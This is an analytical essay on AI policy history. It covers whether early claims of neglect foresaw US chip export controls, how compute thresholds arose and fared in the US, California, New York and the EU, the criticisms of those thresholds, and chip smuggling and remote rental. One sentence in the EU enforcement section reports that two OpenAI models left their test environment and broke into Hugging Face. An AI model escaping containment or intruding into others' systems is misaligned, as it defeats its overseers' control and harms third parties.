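CSET's survey is some evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that donors buy conclusions. Open Philanthropy's $55 million launched CSET, yet CSET's researchers later published evidence against relying too heavily on compute. A funder can still shape a field without dictating results, by deciding which questions people are paid to work on. Few other donors were offering to fund work on AI governance in 2019, which made Open Philanthropy's money especially useful and also gave it an unusual amount of influence.

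## Whether the neglect claims foresaw government action

Critics who say that donors steered AI policy, and researchers who say that they started early enough to help, both assume that a small group outside government changed what governments did. Brundage, Dafoe and their colleagues never predicted chip controls or compute thresholds, so nobody can test their claims against those measures directly. But between them they said, or clearly implied, four things that later events can test:

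- Few people were working on policy for very capable AI.
- Governments were not leading on it.
- The community working on it would grow quickly.
- Policy practice, as opposed to research, would matter only after some years.

### How the four statements held up

The claim that few people worked on AI policy was right in 2017 and still right in 2022, if we count only people who set out to work on long-run risks. Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list of places where serious long-term policy research was under way or might soon start had nine institutions, three of them AI laboratories. Five years later, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, roughly a third of them in strategy, policy or advocacy. His 90% range for the total was 100 to 1,500, so the policy third could have been a few dozen people or several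 hundred. When a reader asked how the number could still be so low, Hilton replied that he was counting strictly and had left out even himself.

He would presumably also have left out the officials who were then finishing the chip rule. If the statement is about who may buy advanced chips, it was already false in 2017, because BIS had been refusing chips to Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015. No count of the AI policy field included officials like Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department between 2018 and 2021 (interviewed in GZERO Media, 2024).

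Brundage's statement about governments covered only fundamentally new ideas on long-term policy, and he acknowledged that this might change. He also named defence and intelligence research agencies that had already funded or done relevant work, including IARPA, Matheny's former agency. In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the same defence act that contained the Export Control Reform Act.

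The statement held until around 2020 for chips and until 2023 for compute thresholds. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how the first Trump administration learned from failure. Its 2019 controls on Huawei were "a humbling experience", according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, because companies argued that goods which never left American shores were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 by expanding the direct product rule. Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, recalled that analysts like him had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the administration had shown the government could use it.

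Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that there would probably be a much more substantial research community within two years, that is, by about the end of 2019. CSET had opened by then with $55 million, so he was right if its staff count. On a narrower definition, his forecast was a few years early, since Wiblin remembered only dozens of people at best around 2021. By 2025, when McAleese estimated 500 people, it had come true on any definition. Dafoe had based the forecast on his view that concern about AI reached social scientists about two years after it reached AI researchers, and he did not foresee ChatGPT.

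The statement about practice needs the most qualification. Brundage expected it to be years before practice became especially critical. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, went further and wrote that policy implementation was mostly stalled until researchers had sorted out the basic questions. He reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete policies too early, partly because an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. But he also thought there might be only a narrow window in which a great many people would be needed at once, and he advised readers to seek influential posts, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act at short notice. (He has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.)

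Five years and four months passed between Brundage's guide and the October 2022 rule, so "some years" was correct, but people had less time than that to prepare. According to the Wire China, President Biden's incoming staff already had instructions during the transition, in the winter of 2020–21, to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a history of Biden's China policy, reports that senior officials had approved an internal technology strategy by the summer of 2021. A student who began a doctorate in 2017 to prepare for AI policy might still have been writing it up then. Officials acted before the strategic clarity Flynn wanted people to wait for had arrived.

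None of the four statements includes a prediction of what governments would do. Dafoe came closest in the same interview, when he suggested that AI might be a "strategic industry" and that countries could return to economic nationalism, each building up its own AI champion. He described states protecting their own companies and didn't mention cutting off a rival's access to hardware.

### Present neglect and future neglect

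"Only ten people work on this" describes the present. Someone choosing a career needs a forecast of what share of the total effort their own work will be, which can be very different from what the current headcount suggests.

The following numbers are invented, though they loosely resemble Dafoe's dozen and McAleese's 500. One field has 10 people and still has 10 eight years later. Another grows from 10 to 500 over the same period, or about 63% a year. By the 1/N rule, a newcomer adds 10% to either field on the first day. But over the eight years, the static field gets 80 worker-years and the growing one gets about 1,000. A newcomer who stays throughout contributes eight worker-years, which is 10% of the first total and 0.8% of the second.

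Now add 200 officials and analysts who already work on chips and whose number stays the same. This figure is also invented.

| Who counts | Newcomer's addition on the first day | Newcomer's addition after eight years | Eight years of work, relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field stays at 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Field grows to 500 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Field stays at 10, plus 200 officials | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
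| Field grows to 500, plus 200 officials | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.3% |

If officials are not counted as part of the field, a newcomer who ignores future growth overstates their contribution about twelvefold. If officials are counted, ignoring growth matters much less, because the field was never nearly empty. Leaving officials out is then the larger mistake, inflating the estimate of the newcomer's first-day contribution by a factor of 21. Saying that the community later grew as promised would be a poor defence of the neglect claims as applied to chip controls.

 

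The right number to add depends on what the officials were doing. If an official who studies chips for military reasons contributes a tenth as much to the newcomer's question as a specialist would, the 200 officials count as 20 specialists, and the newcomer starts at 1/30, or about 3.3%.

A deadline can also raise the value of early work. Suppose the key decision comes after four years, when the growing field has about 70 people. The field will have done only about 124 worker-years by then, so the newcomer's four years make up 3.2% of the total, or 0.4% if all 200 officials are included. People who entered AI governance after 2022 came too late to reduce anyone's share of the contribution to the first chip rule.

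How much credit the newcomer deserves depends on what caused the growth. If early work draws in the later workers, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, the newcomer can take credit for a tenth of the 1,000 worker-years, and the first-day figure is right. If ChatGPT would have brought the later workers in anyway, 0.8% is more accurate.

### Chip controls: researchers or rivalry

On a favourable reading, the neglect claims were useful because they encouraged a few people and one large donor to start early, so the US government could call on people who understood both chips and AI when it was ready to act. Sceptics can reply that rivalry with China would have produced chip controls anyway, and that counts of people working on AI policy missed the national-security officials already working on such controls.

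The most visible evidence for influence is the movement of people into government. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had gone from CSET to the Biden administration, and McGuire had joined from the NSCAI. Khan worked on semiconductor policy at the National Security Council (NSC) and later became the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by the think tank IFP. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought in Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

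These careers show that people who had written in favour of chip controls were in a position to draft them, but they can't show that the research caused the policy. An administration that already wanted controls would hire people who knew how to design them. The Examiner makes a similar point about donors, who often support people who already agree with them.

The link to the neglect claims is weaker still. Buchanan came to AI from the study of cyber operations, and McGuire was on loan from the State Department. Flynn is the clearest personal link. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* records that he was the founding assistant director of Dafoe's centre before he joined CSET, but neither the Wire China nor the Carnegie Endowment names him among those who went to the White House. Funding is a stronger link. Open Philanthropy, which used neglectedness to choose what to fund, gave CSET $97 million between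 2019 and 2021, according to the Examiner.

Participants' accounts, unlike their careers, describe what they were thinking. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that he and others had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020. His article in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 argued that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He recalled a small group arriving in 2021 with this conviction, and said that Sullivan gave them a lot of freedom while most people were preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

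According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC's technology staff shared this conviction. They assumed that AI capabilities would rise exponentially with computing power, and that a small early restriction would therefore have a large effect later. The rule published in October 2022 gave weapons and surveillance as its reasons and did not mention this argument. The staff's argument is the best evidence that research on compute affected officials' reasoning.

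Participants tend to remember their own part best, and the same few people may have spoken to several interviewers. Accounts also differ on who deserves credit for the semiconductor export controls. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Sullivan an architect of the controls, former officials speaking to the Wire China credited Chhabra, and Semafor named Buchanan as a key architect. Chhabra and Buchanan came from CSET, but they needed Sullivan's support.

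Buchanan also told ChinaTalk that the controls made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because the chips were also useful for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. This helps the sceptics, because an official who had never heard of AI governance could have supported the controls. The Pentagon was worried that China's armed forces were catching up.

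Rivalry with China does not fully explain the decision, though, because officials who all regarded China as a rival still disagreed about whether to sell it chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they had an initial plan by late 2021 and then argued about it for months. The Treasury wanted to keep China dependent on American technology, expected China to catch up in any case, and feared that a ban would speed up the growth of China's chip industry. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments wanted tighter limits, and Biden sided with them.

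In August 2025 the second Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The rivalry between the US and China had not faded by then, so rivalry alone can't determine how strict export controls will be.

Khan's first paper on chipmaking equipment came out in December 2019, after both the Huawei listing and the 2015 listings, so it can't have caused either. It preceded the 2022 rule, as did many other events. Chinese military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 created what one former official called an "enabling environment", and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the new H100. These factors help explain why the rule came when it did, but not its contents, which officials had been working on since 2021.

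A citation in an official document would show that an official had read a paper, but not that the paper changed anyone's mind. The rule matched Khan's work on the cut-off but went against his advice on civilian buyers and allies. While still at CSET, he had said that controls should be "targeted" and minimise collateral effects. Khan was working in government when it adopted the broader policy, so his influence as an official is separate from the influence of his papers.

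The researchers probably affected the timing and design of the chip controls more than whether the United States would have any. The measures against Huawei show that a government with no particular interest in AI risk was already willing to cut off chips. The later limit is harder to explain without people who had been thinking about compute for several years, because it applied to a whole country, was defined by the ability to train large models, and was in force weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

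### Compute thresholds: a more direct trail

Rivalry with China explains compute thresholds much less well, because the duty to report fell on American companies. Researchers had proposed similar measures before governments adopted them. The experts who submitted evidence to the UK's compute review in 2022 wanted oversight to rise with the amount of compute. In June 2023, Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted a register of everybody with more than 5,000 chips in one place, and to know something about who was using large numbers of them, and perhaps why. He thought the scheme might start as a voluntary one and that cloud companies could later enforce it.

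Executive Order 14110 followed four months later. It required reports on large clusters, but only those equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, some twenty times as many chips as Heim had suggested. It required companies to provide information, whereas Heim had discussed making access to chips conditional on a licence and good safety practice. The resemblance shows that the idea was available in time for the drafters to use, but not that they got it from Heim.

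On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, gave a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations. Biden signed the order less than six weeks later. In a 2024 letter to Matheny, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that the order captured all six, and repeated Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duties.

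RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter's author opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had captured it, so he had reason to exaggerate RAND's part, while RAND had reason to understate it. Even by RAND's account, its researchers contributed to the order, and Matheny had said openly, days before Biden signed it, that RAND was assisting the White House.

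The match between the testimony and the order is also limited evidence of influence. If RAND was already advising the White House in September, Alstott may have been recommending measures that officials had decided on. The six matching recommendations don't show who chose the figure of 10^26 operations. Executive orders normally cite laws and earlier orders, so the lack of a reference to RAND isn't evidence for or against its influence.

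The main rival explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which put governments under pressure to do something about large AI models. Some kind of reporting duty might have followed whoever was advising them. Companies also contributed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that AI laboratories as well as scholars had supported a threshold. But the pressure to act doesn't explain why the White House chose training compute over a model's test scores, its number of users or its developer's revenue. People who had spent several years working out how to measure training compute gave the White House an option it could write into an order within a year.

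This fits Flynn's advice to be ready at short notice better than the history of the chip controls does. The relevant group was also small. In 2021, Heim found little published research on training compute, and no body of officials comparable to the 200 in the worked example was already regulating it. A newcomer who took up the subject that year could have done a fairly large share of the work that preceded the order.

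The origin of Europe's threshold is harder to trace. Legislators agreed on it about six weeks after the American order. They could have borrowed the idea from the US government, taken it from the same researchers, or reached it through their own negotiations over general-purpose models, and the dates fit all three.

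## 2024–2026: what became of compute thresholds

The American threshold lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal duty to report large training runs. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still set a precedent because it showed that a government can administer reporting based on compute. Nobody found out whether the reports would have been accurate if a developer had wanted to mislead the government. The requirement was also little tested. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a finished model above 10^26 operations, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, though companies may have reported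 planned runs in confidence. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the repeal, had passed 10^26.

### The figure survives in state law

California and New York have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He argued in part that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes much lighter duties. Developers of models above it must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The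 law has applied since 1 January 2026.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The revenue test is a sensible addition because it exempts small companies from the heavier duties even if they cross the threshold. But it doesn't address Newsom's original complaint that a dangerous model could stay below 10^26.

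### Europe: detailed rules, cautious enforcement

The EU kept its threshold and spent 2025 working out how to interpret it. Two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

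The guidelines add a lower threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech, because that is just one kind of task.

Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts and keep checking it against the 10^25 threshold afterwards. A developer who thinks a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk can argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. Promising good safeguards is not enough, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Because the comparison is with the best models of the day, this argument should become easier to win each year for a model just above the threshold.

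The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office planned to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers if those failed (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

This approach had already been tested in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, complaints from businesses that build on the models,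 and reports from whistleblowers.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to ensure the law was fully enforced. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

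The 10^25 threshold has not changed, although the Commission can change it without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies. The Commission promised to brief member states on its plans that September. By the following April it still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act are best known for delaying the rules for high-risk uses, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains. The amended text in *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) still gives 10^25.

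### The case against counting training compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made an early and forceful case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon become outdated. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, draws on her paper but grants that compute is easy to measure and compare, often early in a model's development. Cohere builds large models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

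One of Hooker's examples is the smallest Llama 3 model, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in training compute is much smaller, because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, a ratio of roughly five. Counting FLOP picks up the extra training data, which counting parameters would miss. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute in under eight months is a problem for any threshold meant to last.

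**Better algorithms.** BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. EU legislators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. Three years is 4.5 halvings, so if the trend held, a model with the same ability would now need

10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's own examples of models with roughly one to a few billion parameters used up to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This extrapolation is crude, since an average saving in compute may not apply to every ability, and the dangerous ones may be exceptions. But the error would have to be very large for 10^25 FLOP to mark any particular level of ability.

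**Compute used after training.** A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers, and it often does better the more it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If it instead makes 100 attempts, each with 20,000 tokens of working, so that a program can pick the best, it needs about 4 × 10^17 operations, or 4,000 times as many. None of this changes the model's training total, and the user rather than the developer may decide how much compute to use.

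According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses after training to reason at length or make repeated attempts. The paper suggests that a model used this way might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers directly. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but it would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

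Reasoning models weaken thresholds more than they weaken chip controls. Someone who trains a modest model and then runs it at great length still needs many chips, which export controls can restrict.

**Distillation, merging and fine-tuning.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large parent. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that this separates a model's abilities from the original training run. Since the Commission leaves the parent's own training out of the student's total but counts the writing of private training text, the result can depend on whether that text is public. Suppose that a student with 50 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, all written by a parent with 400 billion active parameters:

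- Training the student takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the developer keeps the text private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the student crosses the threshold. An identical student would stay well below the threshold if the text were publicly available, because only the first figure would count.

A developer who merges two models by averaging their parameters must add their training compute together. If each model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model crosses the threshold without further training.

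New York's legislators tried to close the gap for distillation. The bill they passed in June 2025, before the negotiations with the governor, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify another company's model. They normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold for a whole new model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning typically used about 1% of the original compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14%. The Commission describes the test as mainly forward-looking and concedes that few modifications meet it today, so nearly everyone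 who fine-tunes is exempt for now.

### Thresholds as a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this criticism in their 2024 reply to Hooker. Training compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which roughly predicts its abilities, which roughly predict the risk. Each link is imperfect, so they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they thought Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds were for. In their view, a threshold should pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which safety measures the developer must take.

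They argued that compute has advantages over other measures for that job. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or the data. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies. Other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users, without assuming that each is dangerous.

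The strongest later evidence on this dispute comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the Commission's own research centre. It still recommends compute as the best measure available before a model's release, but reports that the link between ability and the compute used in pre-training (the large initial run, before any fine-tuning) has weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

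The clearest reversal was over which computation to count toward a threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, because later stages used little compute and developers repeated them too often to measure. They also doubted that improvements after pre-training would advance a model by several generations. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, according to an outside estimate. Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, at any stage. (They note that not every author endorses every claim.) California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

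Compute thresholds can still serve as a filter after this correction, but they guard against only one kind of mistake. Later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, which takes some paperwork and an evaluator's time, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that stays below it. Better algorithms, long reasoning and distillation all cause this second kind of mistake. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it must first notice the model, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

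Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for the very largest models, whose developers are the most likely to produce new abilities. Erben and colleagues would therefore use a threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and no longer to mark a fixed level of ability.

### How many models are above the thresholds

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level, and there may have been a handful more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide.

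Later figures are less reliable. TechJack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* cites another outlet's report that Epoch AI counted more than 30 models in May 2026. A different TechJack Solutions article gives only 12 for April 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own count from a year earlier, unless it covers a narrower set of models. Even "more than 30" is probably too low by now, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months.

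Falling costs explain much of the growth. Using optimistic assumptions about chip rental, Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. They also cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, which a mid-sized company can afford.

No comparably solid count exists for 10^26. At least one model, Grok 3, had probably passed it by early 2025, and the largest training runs have kept growing since. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25. All such counts rest largely on outside estimates, and they overstate the number of companies affected because one developer may have several models.

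Thirty models is already more than Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine, and it leaves the EU's evaluation unit with little more than one person per model. They recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower threshold also captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Raising it would reduce false alarms, but the regulator would miss more of the efficient models that critics worry about.

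### Which questions now have answers

Regulators now have a workable way to count training compute. The Commission's guidelines cover distillation, merging, generated data and chips of different precision, and they accept estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design. They exclude compute used for experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers. The Commission warns that these exclusions may change. However, Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works for all model designs and ways of training.

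Checking the count is much harder. Ansari found that the American, European and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The open letter of November 2026 called for this capacity. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both kinds of estimate and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But by that measure, a developer with a better algorithm looks the same as one that has under-reported. The permitted error of 30% also means that an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

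On when to update a threshold, there are detailed proposals but no agreed purpose. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, or a figure that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. That would suit a regulator who wants to follow the leading models. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold of this kind to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator who wants to catch everything with a given level of ability needs to lower the figure as algorithms improve. The two aims have moved far apart since December 2023:

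| Aim | Threshold in December 2026, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Keep catching the same ability, if the compute needed halves every eight months | about 4 × 10^23 |
| Leave the figure alone | 10^25 |
| Keep pace with the largest runs, if they grow fourfold a year | about 6 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The gap comes from a disagreement about what the threshold is for, so more measurement won't close it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the figure. Concern about a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, is a reason to lower it, since a model remains dangerous when someone else trains a better one.

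Researchers have also proposed ways to replace or supplement compute thresholds. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method that combines scores from several general tests, such as questions in science, mathematics and programming, into a single measure of ability. A regulator would then compare each model with a chosen reference model. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but only after training, and Heim and Koessler warn that such tests go out of date quickly. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a trigger based on how widely people use a model. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but it is of little use against a single user with a dangerous model, and nobody can measure usage before release.

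None of these measures establishes how a model's capabilities translate into risk, which Erben and colleagues describe as poorly understood. There is also no accepted rule for when a heavily modified model counts as a new one, or for how a law should treat a capability that appears only when a user pays for a lot of computing.

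## 2023–2026: chips diverted through third countries or rented remotely

The American chip controls outlasted the American compute threshold, but they had two gaps. A buyer in a third country could pass chips on to a company barred from receiving them, which is known as diversion. A Chinese company could also legally rent the same chips from a data centre abroad. The US government had no rule in force against both until November 2026.

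### Who saw the gaps first

Khan had pointed out the rental gap and proposed customer checks in January 2021, before any country-wide controls on AI chips existed. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Heim developed the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted companies that sell large amounts of computing power to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks already have to.

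Rental was legal because BIS did not count it as an export. The customer gets the results of a computation but no chip or controlled software. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet falls outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This view was reasonable in 2009, when hardly anybody rented computers to train large AI models.

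The first detailed public study of diversion was probably *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird wrote for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in October 2023. They thought smuggling was already happening on a limited scale and could grow. Their proposals included a register of chips, random inspections of buyers, more money for BIS, and licences for exports to the most important third countries.

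BIS knew about both problems when it revised its chip rule the same month. The revision extended licence requirements to more countries, but not to Singapore or Malaysia.

### Two rules that came to nothing

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This was close to what Khan, Egan and Heim had asked for, but a provider that reported a customer could generally keep renting to it. The proposal also did not cover a data centre in Malaysia that belonged to a Malaysian company and sold its own services. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office, and the part about AI training lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

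The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, was far more ambitious. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, and it sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy with few restrictions, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Every other country had a quota, which it could double through an agreement with the US government. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic quota at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the chip score that BIS introduced in 2023, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

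A quota limits diversion even if no one detects it. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, no more than 50,000 can be diverted from it, however lax its customs officers are. But the quota limits honest buyers there too. The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Companies and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it was still unclear what form the replacement would take.

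The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which led companies to ask whether an older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad into a section that BIS then said it would not enforce. Guidance dated 31 May 2026, more than a year after that announcement, confirmed that the requirement still applied (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

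Under that guidance, a Chinese company needed a licence to put 1,000 advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent 1,000 identical chips from a Malaysian company there without one.

### Selling to China directly

The Trump administration kept changing its policy on direct sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it promised to grant the licences, a month before the 15% revenue deal. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

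In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25%. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the level at which chips had needed a licence since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the decision into effect. BIS would now consider applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

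The rule required that the chips already be on sale in the United States, and a seller could ship no more than half as many to China as it sold to American customers. An independent laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Applicants also had to list remote users in China and certain other countries, so BIS was asking about rental ten months before it issued its general rule on rental. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a heated debate over whether the conditions were too weak, or so strict that nobody could sell anything.

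BIS still granted licences. US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and their combined TPP depends on the mix of models. It would be about 2 billion if all were H20s and about 14 billion if all were H200s.

### How many chips were diverted

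Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they had to rely on press reports and other public evidence.

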